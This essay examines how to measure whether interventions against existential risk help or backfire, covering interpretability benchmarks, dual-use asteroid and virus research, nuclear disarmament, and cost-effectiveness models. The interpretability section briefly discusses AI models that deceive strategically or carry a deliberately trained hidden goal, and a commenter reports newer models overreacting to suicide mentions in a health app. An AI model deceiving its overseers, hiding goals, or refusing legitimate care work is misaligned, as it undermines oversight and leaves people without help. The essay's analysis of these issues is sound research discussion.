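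Nanda and colleagues mention another possible explanation: the pattern also contained ideas related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened. If they are right, a perfect score was no longer evidence of good behaviour outside the test. Checking whether a benchmark correlates with capabilities would not reliably catch this problem, because even when the correlation is low, the score can fail to reflect real behaviour.

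### What interpretability researchers should measure

The researchers who subtracted that pattern work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025 the team announced that it had turned to more practical work. It said it would judge this work by *proxy tasks*, concrete problems on today's models that have a measurable result and some connection to the real goal.

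The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's internal activity using a few active features at a time, and researchers hope that each feature will match a recognisable concept. The team judged new designs by how much information this description lost. The losses shrank, but nobody knew how small they had to be for the method to be useful.

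The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor when it used them to make a model forget things. The autoencoders did help researchers find things they hadn't been looking for, such as a goal that someone had deliberately trained into a model. The team scaled back the work, and doubts it could have made that decision confidently from the loss figures alone.

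Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their own proxies can fail. They point out that a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. They also discuss an exercise in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Those researchers had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work in a real case.

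Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He agrees that a field needs feedback but thinks work towards this aim already gets it. For example, researchers can propose that a small circuit inside a network produces some behaviour, replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with averages, and see whether the behaviour persists. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen components of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although they did this in models they had trained to be easy to interpret.

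Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures proposed. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve before its measures stop being useful. One commenter on his post was more pessimistic, arguing that no person could keep in mind all the detail that a large model contains.

The two camps differ most over how far results on today's models will carry over to later ones. Gao argues that a fix may stop working without warning if nobody knows why it works, while people who understand it can tell when it is about to fail. Nanda and colleagues reply that the first really dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones, and that if they don't, nearly all experimental safety research loses value. The autoencoder episode supports their claim that a convenient measure can mislead a capable team for months, but it provides no evidence on whether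 success at proxy tasks predicts success with a future model trying to avoid detection.

Other critics worry about how the measure affects the researchers who use it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who try to pursue both understanding and measurable results will end up pursuing only the results. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do because they enjoy it. They suggest exploring for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then checking whether the idea helps with any real task.

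### Measurable problems and dangerous ones

A researcher can test every step of her work and still have chosen the wrong problem. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that this is a serious danger in AI safety. He calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot. A failure that shows up in a benchmark is easier to explain to a chief executive than a philosophical puzzle, though legible and measurable don't mean the same thing.

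Wei Dai assumes that leaders will probably not release a powerful AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward. This leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems, which won't delay the release because leaders don't know about them. So work on highly legible problems may have little value or may even raise the risk, while explaining an illegible problem to the people in charge is almost as good as solving it. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he lists examples of illegible problems, including the chance that AI systems will be bad at philosophy and make catastrophic mistakes because of it.

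Several commenters rejected the assumption about leaders. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release systems with obvious faults anyway, fixing those faults doesn't bring the release forward by much, but does make the systems safer. The same commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Wei Dai himself cites a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve the legible problems of current models to learn how to solve the harder ones.

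Nanda's team fears that researchers without feedback will fool themselves, and Wei Dai fears that researchers will choose problems whose solutions make little difference. A researcher can address both concerns by choosing an obscure problem because she thinks it is dangerous, then looking for predictions that would reveal her mistakes within a few weeks. Such predictions are harder to find for philosophical questions than for questions about sewage, and for some philosophical questions nobody has yet proposed any.

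Even Wei Dai's preferred work, making problems legible to executives and officials, has a proxy, which is adoption. Someone doing this work can find out whether those people have come to understand a problem, for instance by asking them. The work's effectiveness depends on whether they would then delay a profitable system, which his critics doubt.

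## How a well-meant intervention can raise the risk

People who try to lower existential risk sometimes raise it. They may build a tool that can also be used as a weapon, or do research that makes the hazard arrive sooner. Their success may make others careless, their project may take people away from better work, and an attacker may learn something useful from their warnings. Counting users or citations doesn't measure any of these harms.

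### Channels of harm

Some protective tools also work as weapons. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one toward Earth. Techniques for making AI systems obey have a similar problem, because a small group could use obedient systems to seize power. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, accepted this point in an October 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

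Safety research can also speed up the development of a dangerous technology. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. They meant it as safety research, but OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Critics think this drew money and competitors into the field sooner. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that the speed-up was small because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful.

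Protection may make people complacent. Suppose food reserves would cut by 20% the chance that a nuclear war ends civilisation, but leaders who know about the reserves become 5% more likely to start a war. The overall risk of civilisation ending this way still falls by 16%, because 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84. The chance of war would have to rise by 25% to cancel the benefit. Few people expect food reserves to have so large an effect, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Karnofsky similarly worries that if AI alignment research produces a method that works fairly well, people could think the problem is solved and move on too early.

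Displacement is easier to quantify. Suppose a new project produces 10 units of benefit and hires four researchers whose previous work produced 2.7 units each. The world loses 10.8 units of benefit to gain 10, a net effect of −0.8, although counting only the project's output would show a benefit of 10. If the four would otherwise have left the field for jobs with no effect on the risk, the net effect is 10. An idea can displace a better one in the same way, for instance if an exciting alignment method fails after everyone has dropped the one that would have worked. Safeguards can also drive users away from newer models. One commenter on *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* wrote that his health-care application still runs on old models because newer ones overreact when a patient mentions suicide.

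Finally, an intervention can raise the risk by spreading dangerous information. Someone who warns about a weapon usually has to explain why it would work, and nobody can take the explanation back. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, Ruhl (2023) deliberately leaves out what currently makes biological weapons hard to develop. As a result, readers can't check the part of the argument that rests on those details.

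### Asteroid deflection

In the early 1990s some American weapons scientists wanted to prepare nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro thought this would be more dangerous than the asteroids. Their 1994 paper, *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the odds of finding a large asteroid on course to hit Earth during the twenty-first century at about 1 in 5,000. They argued that anyone able to turn such an asteroid away could, with somewhat more effort, turn a passing one towards Earth. They couldn't say how likely this was, but thought it was probably much more likely than a natural impact.

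Their example was an asteroid called 1991 OA, which explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer into Earth in 2070. Among the roughly 100 large asteroids known at the time, only about one a century would come close enough to be steered into Earth. But astronomers thought there were about 2,000 in all, so a complete catalogue would include some 20 candidates a century. Even the search for asteroids would therefore help an attacker.

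Sagan and Ostro still supported the search, which they thought would probably give decades of warning. They wanted to delay building a deflection system until someone found an asteroid that needed deflecting, since waiting would reduce safety very little and later technology would be cheaper and safer. The argument is weaker for long-period comets, which give a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought the world couldn't afford a defence against those anyway.

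*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a reply published by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, argues mainly that making an asteroid hit Earth is harder than making it miss (an SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet). An attacker has to steer the asteroid onto one small target, while a defender has months to push it anywhere else. States with nuclear weapons gain little from a weapon that arrives months after the dispute and would also harm their own side, and a group that wants to kill everyone would find a pathogen cheaper. The reply concedes that armed forces have sometimes built weapons of doubtful use, such as the Soviet Union's biological arsenal, and that asteroid weapons might appeal more to people living on other planets. After it appeared, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours revised its page on space governance, which had cited Sagan's warning.

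The reply makes deliberate misuse look unlikely, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to build a large deflection system early. If the warning time is decades, even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit of having the system ready. The best argument against waiting is that an untested method might fail when people need it.

NASA has since tested a gentler method than nuclear explosions. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres across that circles a larger asteroid. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026), the collision cut 33 minutes from Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes. The European Space Agency's Hera probe reached the pair in November 2026 to measure the mass of Dimorphos, which researchers need to calculate how much momentum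 the crash transferred. The test showed that people can move a small asteroid. Steering a large one onto a chosen target is much harder, and nobody has yet had the means to try it, so we can infer little from the lack of attempts about how tempting it would be.

A mission with no hostile purpose can also endanger people. If a spacecraft deflects an asteroid too little to make it miss Earth, the impact point may move from one country to another, putting at risk people whom the asteroid had not threatened. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls this the "Real Deflection Dilemma". A mission can therefore lower the total danger while raising it for some people, who would have good reason to want a say in the decision.

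### Virus discovery

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to find unknown animal viruses before they infected people. Washington State University, which led the work, planned to collect more than 800,000 samples in up to 12 countries and expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. The researchers would focus on the viral families that include the viruses behind COVID-19, Ebola and Nipah, and would study which new viruses might threaten people. Supporters hoped governments could then monitor the places where those viruses circulated and vaccine developers could start work early.

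Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected most strongly to working out which viruses were dangerous. A collection of thousands of obscure viruses is little use to an attacker, since hardly any could cause a pandemic and nobody knows which. If researchers show that one could probably spread between people, and publish its genome, everyone able to build a virus from synthetic DNA can learn which one to build. Esvelt thought thousands of people already had the skill. He also doubted the benefit, because developers can't test whether a vaccine protects people from a virus that nobody has caught. Other critics worried about the sampling, since a field worker might catch a virus from a bat and carry it to a city it would not otherwise have reached.

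The programme's defenders responded to the worry about sampling by arguing that people who hunt, farm and live near wild animals already meet these viruses every day, so a few careful field teams add little exposure. USAID also said that the programme would not alter viruses to make them more dangerous. Neither reply addresses Esvelt's main objection, which applies even when the viruses are natural and researchers gather the information safely.

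USAID ended the programme in July 2023, after scientists, White House officials and senators had questioned its safety, the journalist David Willman reported in the *BMJ* that September. No one knows whether ending it lowered the risk. The record of an earlier USAID programme, PREDICT, doesn't settle the dispute. PREDICT found about a thousand new animal viruses but gave no warning of COVID-19, and there is no public evidence that an attacker ever used its findings. Sewage monitoring provides some of the same benefit with less of this danger, because it detects viruses that are already spreading and doesn't produce a list of others that could spread.

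### Nuclear disarmament

Ruhl claims that donors can't be sure whether the interventions they fund do good or harm. He tests this claim on eliminating nuclear weapons because few interventions seem more obviously good. He concludes that complete disarmament, even if it were politically possible, might not clearly lower the total risk.

One common argument against disarmament is that nuclear weapons have prevented another world war. Ruhl gives this argument little weight, citing the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. If great-power wars break out at random, averaging two per century, the chance of none from 1945 to 2023 is about 21%, so the long peace could easily be luck.

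Ruhl takes more seriously the objection that states that give up nuclear weapons might turn to biological weapons to deter their enemies. An engineered disease that was stolen or leaked from a laboratory could spread worldwide, whereas a stolen warhead can destroy one city. Even states that wanted only defences would handle dangerous pathogens in more laboratories, making accidents more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nuclear disarmament would remove a 0.1% chance of extinction this century, but that a biological arms race would add a 1% chance. Disarmament would then raise the total risk if it were more than 10% likely to lead to such a race. People who agree that nuclear war is terrible can still disagree about whether disarmament would raise or lower the total risk, because they disagree about how likely that race is.

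There is some evidence that states treat biological and nuclear weapons as substitutes. Britain and France moved money from biological to nuclear programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s. According to the scholar Malcolm Dando, the Nixon administration gave up biological weapons partly because many countries could make them, whereas few could make nuclear ones. Ruhl admits that states have mostly switched from biological to nuclear weapons, not the reverse. When the post-war powers could choose, they all chose nuclear weapons, which suggests that they thought biological ones were inferior. He worries that advances in biology and AI may change that.

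Other historical cases are evidence against substitution. The Soviet Union built up a huge secret biological programme while its nuclear arsenal was still growing. South Africa, the only country to build its own nuclear weapons and then give them up, dismantled six bombs around 1990 and closed its chemical and biological programme a few years later. But its government was about to hand over power, so its example may not apply to a great power with rivals.

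The main argument for disarmament is the risk of keeping the weapons. Ruhl combines published estimates into a chance of nuclear war of just under 1% a year, or 63% over a century if that rate stayed constant. He considers all such figures deeply flawed, and most of those wars would not end humanity. Complete disarmament has never happened, so nobody has observed how states behave afterwards. His argument suggests that anyone campaigning for disarmament should also care about controls on biological weapons, though it doesn't show that disarmament would be harmful.

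### Early warnings about AI

By 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent nearly two decades warning that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might kill everyone. That year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

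Altman's claim has some historical support. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped organise. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and co-founded OpenAI the following year. Persuading people that advanced AI is dangerous requires first persuading them that it is possible, and an ambitious listener may conclude that he should build it before someone worse does.

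The opposing argument is that AI would have advanced at about the same speed without the warnings. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition came from academic researchers who were not responding to them, and large technology companies were soon competing to hire such researchers. On this view, the warnings mainly influenced who led the field and how much those people worried about safety. That influence might have been worth some acceleration, depending on how much the warnings sped up AI and how much difference the founders' concern has made.

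Open Philanthropy made a similar bet in 2017, when it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. It expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety. The grant was a substantial share of the roughly $130 million in donations OpenAI has said it received, but tiny compared with the billions Microsoft later invested.

The influence is hard to assess because nobody can say what OpenAI would have done with a different board. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which by then included another former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. Board seats therefore gave less control than a donor might have hoped, though they may have affected earlier decisions.

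### Crucial considerations

In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom discussed *crucial considerations*, which are facts or arguments that reverse or greatly change the judgement of an action. In one of his examples, a person decides to vote because it may help the better candidate win. She then notices that one vote almost never decides an election, and plans to spend the hour on something more useful. Then she realises that an election affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it may be worth an hour. Each argument is reasonable, and which decision seems right depends on how many of them she has thought of.

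The dispute over asteroids has the same form. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a deflection system that would stop any large asteroid. The table uses the impact odds given earlier and invented figures for misuse. Each row adds an argument to the ones above it.

| Argument added | Natural risk removed, per century | Misuse risk added, per century | Net change in the risk of an impact |
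|---|---|---|---|
| A large asteroid might hit Earth | 0.020% | none | down 0.020 points |
| Someone might turn the system into a weapon | 0.020% | 0.100% | up 0.080 points |
| Hitting Earth is hard, and attackers have cheaper weapons | 0.020% | 0.002% | down 0.018 points |
| Astronomers have already found 95% of large asteroids and none of them will hit | 0.001% | 0.002% | up 0.001 points |

The sign changes three times. Someone who stopped after any row would have a sensible argument and no warning that the next row would overturn it. The last result is so close to zero that a slightly different guess about misuse would reverse its sign again.

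In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded an institute to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years he concluded that such an AI would probably be disastrous unless people first learned to control its goals, and the institute turned to safety research. If Altman is right about the institute's influence, its warnings then helped speed up AI development, as Yudkowsky had come to fear.

Bostrom suggested partial remedies, including more research to find the missing considerations and avoiding hasty, irreversible steps. But research takes time, and if the danger is growing, waiting could either raise or lower the risk.

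### The unilateralist's curse

The danger that someone misjudges an action grows when many people can each take it alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. Even if everyone in the group is careful and well-meaning, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them.

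Suppose publishing has a true value of −1, but nobody knows this. Each scientist makes an independent estimate, equal to the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Anyone whose estimate is above zero will publish. A single scientist will do so by mistake about 16% of the time. For a group of N, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.84^N

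With five scientists the chance is about 58%, and with 20 it is about 97%. The chance rises even if each scientist is just as careful and as good at estimating, because the highest of several estimates tends to be far too high. The highest of five averages about +0.16 when the true value is −1.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose several remedies. The scientists can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can also let the group decide, by a vote or through an institution with authority to choose. With a majority vote, the five would publish only about 3% of the time. If they can't communicate, each can allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence than usual. If each published only when their own estimate was above +1.5, the chance of publication would also fall to about 3%.

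The stricter personal rule would prevent some good publications. If publishing had a value of +1, a majority vote would approve it about 97% of the time, but under the stricter rule somebody would publish only about 84% of the time. A vote works better because it uses everybody's estimate. But if all five rely on the same mistaken study, they will err in the same direction and the vote will not correct them. And a lone dissenter is sometimes right, so a habit of deferring to the group would silence some people who ought to speak out. The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action, because the outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate and the group will reject too many good ideas.

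Missions to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass close to Earth in 2029, could raise the risk of an impact. Boley and Byers (2021), in *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, note that Apophis has many "keyholes", small regions of space where its passage would put it on course for a later impact. A spacecraft that hit Apophis by accident might nudge it into a keyhole, and the publicity could tempt private groups to send their own missions. Each group might reasonably think its own mission safe, but the chance of an accident would grow with every launch. Boley and Byers argue for restricting some missions even where this means giving up scientific results. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, made up of 18 space agencies, works to build agreement on planetary defence, but a private company can launch without belonging to it.

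### How confident an expert can be

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone working on a well-defined AI safety project could be at least 60% confident of doing good, or whether it was more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49". He meant that the chance of a positive effect was barely above 50%, and he expected learning about further considerations to push it closer to 50%.

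Karnofsky was talking about effects on the whole long-term future. Wiblin thought that over the next 20 to 50 years, the odds of alignment or security research helping rather than harming might reach 60 to 40, though most of it would probably make no difference. Karnofsky largely agreed that more confidence is reasonable when the goal is narrower. He added that giving out bed nets against malaria would also come out close to 50/50 if judged by its effects on all future generations. Some philosophers go further and say nobody can judge such effects at all. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* paraphrases Karnofsky as putting a 49% chance on making things worse, which leaves out his focus on the long-term future and the possibility of having no effect.

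Karnofsky thinks well-meant interventions can backfire mainly because reducing one danger of AI can increase another. He fears that AI systems might take over, and also that the wrong people might use AI to do so. Concentrating AI in a few closely watched projects may reduce the first danger but increase the second, while spreading it widely may do the reverse. Almost any policy pushes toward one or the other, and even technical research influences policy. He also mentions much smaller ways to do harm, such as irritating an important person at the wrong moment.

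When Wiblin asked whether doubling all the work on AI safety would also have only a 51% chance of helping, Karnofsky said the odds would probably be better, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the projects are independent, 2,500 of them have about an 84% chance of doing good overall, and 10,000 have about a 98% chance. But mistakes that the projects share don't cancel out, so if the whole field is wrong about which danger matters more, adding projects adds to the harm.

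Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important cause to work on. But because it is so uncertain whether that work does good or harm, he doesn't believe it beats the alternatives by orders of magnitude. He advises people who want a smaller but more reliable benefit to consider global poverty or farm animal welfare.

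## Explicit cost-effectiveness models and their errors

People who say that one cause beats another by orders of magnitude usually rely on an explicit cost-effectiveness model. An analyst splits the path from a donation to a safer world into steps, puts a number on each, and multiplies the numbers to get a cost per life saved, which she can compare with that of an ordinary charity. Accepting the answer from one such chain is the core of what Karnofsky calls sequence thinking.

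### Building a model

Suppose a $10 million project would design a cheap mask that blocks airborne germs far better than present ones do. With invented numbers, an analyst might set out the steps like this:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that an engineered pandemic kills everyone this century | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of that risk that better masks could remove | 10% |
| Chance that the project produces a working design | 10% |
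| Chance that nobody else would have produced one in time | 10% |

The product is one in a million. For eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected lives saved, at $1,250 per life. GiveWell estimated about $2,100 per death averted for its vaccination grant, so the masks look more cost-effective.

Then a colleague points out that a design protects nobody unless some government makes and stores the masks beforehand, and she puts the chance of that at 1%. The reduction in risk falls to one in 100 million, the expected lives saved fall to 80, and the cost rises to $125,000 a life, about 60 times the charity's. All four original numbers may have been right, and checking them again would not have revealed the missing one.

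Leaving out a condition for success can only make a project look too good, because the model should multiply the project's value by the probability that the condition holds, which is at most one. Leaving out benefits makes the project look too bad, and leaving out harms can make a harmful project look beneficial.

Errors in the steps she did include also compound. If her typical error on each of the four steps is a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is a factor of 3^√4, or nine. Her $1,250 estimate then becomes a range of roughly $140 to $11,000, with a fair chance that the true figure lies outside it.

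### Two published models

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered spending $250 billion over a century to bring health systems around the world up to international standards. They used the formula

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost, N is the expected number of biological extinction events per century, L is the number of life-years lost in one, and R is the proportion of the risk that the spending removes. They set R at 1% and L at 10¹⁶, which is what ten billion people would live through in a million years. With those values the formula reduces to $0.0025 / N. They took N from three kinds of evidence:

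| Basis for N | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes | 0.05% to 2% | $5 to $0.13 |
| Accidents in research on potential pandemic viruses | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $1,600 to $31 |
| Extrapolation from past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $50 to $18 |

They concluded that the cost was probably between ten cents and tens of dollars per life-year. By comparison, GiveWell's top charities cost about $100 per life-year, according to *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a paper on how uncertainty about the value of the future affects such models.

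Millett and Snyder-Beattie report values of N that differ by a factor of more than 12,000, but they give only a single value for R, 1%, even though it is the only number that describes the effect of the spending. The result depends most on L. Someone who has no idea whether the distant future will be good or bad might count only people alive today, which makes L about 4 × 10¹¹ by the estimate in *Axiological Cluelessness*. That is 25,000 times smaller than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's value, so even the lowest cost in the table rises to about $3,100 per life-year.

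In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their analysis. They ask whether the rules the United States government already applies to road safety would justify funding a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. Those rules use the *value of a statistical life*, the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to preventing one expected death.

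| Input | Cautious value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over the decade | $400 billion | A federal budget request, published proposals and rough allowances, rounded up from $320 billion |
| Cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people | 0.1 percentage points | Their own judgement |
| An American's chance of dying in one | 5/9 | At least five billion deaths among fewer than nine billion people, with equal risk for all |
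| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | Bottom of the Department of Transportation's range |
| Discount for delay | 7% a year for ten years | Highest rate in federal guidance |

Among 330 million Americans, the programme saves about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting, about 60% more than the programme costs. With the values that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a 0.5-point cut in risk, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

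Every input except the 0.1-point cut in risk has at least a rough source. To defend that number, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours that differ wherever we are uncertain. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds, which they call a low bar. On their cautious values, the programme would fail the test if it actually cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points, so the 0.1 estimate has little room for error.

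We can also compare the estimated reduction with the total risk. Shulman and Thornley combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war into a 17% risk per century, or 1.85% per decade. The programme would then remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk on the cautious value and more than a quarter on the preferred one. Neither fraction seems absurd, but both assume that the measures lower the risk rather than raise it, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge in a footnote that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

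An intervention can also pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be poor value for a donor. Counting everyone in the world, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is cheap for a government willing to spend $7 million to save an American, but a donor could save a Nigerian child for $2,100.

A better argument for the pandemic measures starts with COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. If the measures lowered the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than they cost. This argument doesn't require estimating anything unprecedented, but it still relies on a judgment that the measures would prevent one in five such pandemics.

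### A model of one donation

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, a law that requires developers of the largest AI models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. When Bores ran for Congress in October 2025, Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) modeled the cost-effectiveness of donating to him.

The first half estimates how much donations raise Bores's chance of winning the Democratic primary. Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, and the cost of each extra vote at $300. So $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at roughly $190,000 a point. Neyman thought launch-day donations were worth 2.5 times as much, because they attract endorsements, and he took off about 10% for the opposing money they might provoke. These adjustments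 lowered the cost to $85,000 a point.

The second half estimates what a victory does to existential risk:

| Step | Neyman's value |
|---|---|
| Difference in existential risk between generally wise and unwise US government decisions on AI | 5 percentage points |
| Share of those decisions' importance that belongs to Congress | 10% |
| Improvement in Congress from having Bores there | 2% |
| Multiplier for influence outside Congress, such as a cabinet post | 2 |

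The product is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. A launch-day donation of $85,000 would therefore lower existential risk by two in a million. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, the donation would save 16,000 lives in expectation at about $5 each, roughly 1/400 of the vaccination grant's cost per life.

Neyman took his turnout figure of about 90,000 from past elections. His estimate of $300 per vote began as a $100 rule of thumb, of which he wrote, "Sorry, I don't have a good source." He tripled it because the district is rich and its television advertising is expensive. Michael Dickens rebuilt the first half of the model in *Epistemic spot check* and found the structure reasonable, but called the multiplier for early money and the discount for opposing money "completely made up". Neyman gave a 50% chance that the true cost per point was between $40,000 and $170,000. Dickens's range was wider,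 from $36,000 to $380,000, mostly because nobody knows what a vote costs.

These checks covered the easier half. Dickens put off estimating the effect on legislation and the effect of legislation on extinction risk. Neyman gave no range for the second half. If the 2% should have been 0.2%, the cost per life is ten times higher, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show which figure is right.

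The first half got some feedback. Two months before the vote, Neyman estimated in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that $3,500 would gain about five votes, down from the twelve he had originally expected. More money had entered the race than he had foreseen, so each extra dollar had less effect. He put the effect of $3,500 at a little over 0.01 points, or nearly $350,000 a point. Part of this fourfold rise in cost was expected, since launch day had passed.

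CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) reported that Lasher won the primary in June 2026. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"* gives him 39.1% of the vote to 34% for Bores, and estimates that super PACs (political groups that can spend without limit) backed by technology and AI companies spent $27 million. Neyman had assumed that the super PAC he expected to oppose Bores would spend about $2 million if extra donations drew it into the race.

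The defeat is weak evidence about whether the donation was a good bet, because Neyman had given Bores only a 20% chance of winning at first and 30% later. But the donation could have done more harm than good. Neyman thought the hostile super PAC, which AI investors funded, wanted to take credit for a defeat and frighten other politicians away from AI safety. His original model accounted for this only by setting the discount at about 10% instead of 8.5%. A donor who thinks a well-funded defeat frightens politicians more than an obscure one would need to add a separate negative term.

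### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Late in 2025 Neyman wrote that a donation to Bores that month was about 25 times better than one to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund. He had been comparing opportunities for some time, and the fact that this one ranked highest is a reason to think the estimate was too high.

James Smith and Robert Winkler explained in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) why the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated. Suppose an analyst's errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If she picks the option with the highest estimate, she will still tend to pick one she has overestimated. When all the options have the same true value, the highest of three estimates exceeds it by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, the highest of ten by 1.54, and the highest of a hundred by 2.5. The overestimate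 therefore grows with the number of options she compares. The unilateralist's curse has the same statistical cause, except that there the estimates come from different people.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the curse also distorts the ranking. A donor might compare ten proven charities, each worth 10 units per dollar and measured with a standard error of 1, with ten speculative projects, each worth only 5 and measured with a standard error of 10. On average, the highest estimate will be about 11.5 among the charities and about 20 among the speculative projects. A donor who follows the estimates will therefore usually fund a speculative project and do half as much good as they would by funding a charity.

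GiveWell has found sizeable errors even in a field where it can check its estimates afterwards. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a researcher discusses a programme that turned out about twice as cost-effective as expected, and concludes that GiveWell's estimates before a grant are "pretty noisy". An underestimate like this is compatible with the curse, which is a tendency across many choices, so some chosen interventions still beat their estimates.

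### Weighing an estimate against a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to begin with a *prior*, a view of how good options of this kind usually are, and let each estimate move it only as far as the estimate's reliability warrants. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, urged donors to do the same in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). If the prior and the estimate's errors both follow bell curves, the corrected value is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

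corrected value = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the mean of the prior and s is its standard deviation, while x is the estimate and e is its standard error. The smaller e is, the more weight the estimate gets relative to the prior, so a vague estimate hardly changes the result.

The figure of $5 a life makes a good test. If a dollar given to the vaccination charity does 1 unit of good, the claim is that a dollar donated to Bores does 400. Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate has a standard error of 400, as large as the claim itself. The estimate then has a weight of 1/160,000 against the prior's weight of 1, and the corrected value is 1.002, almost the same as the prior mean.

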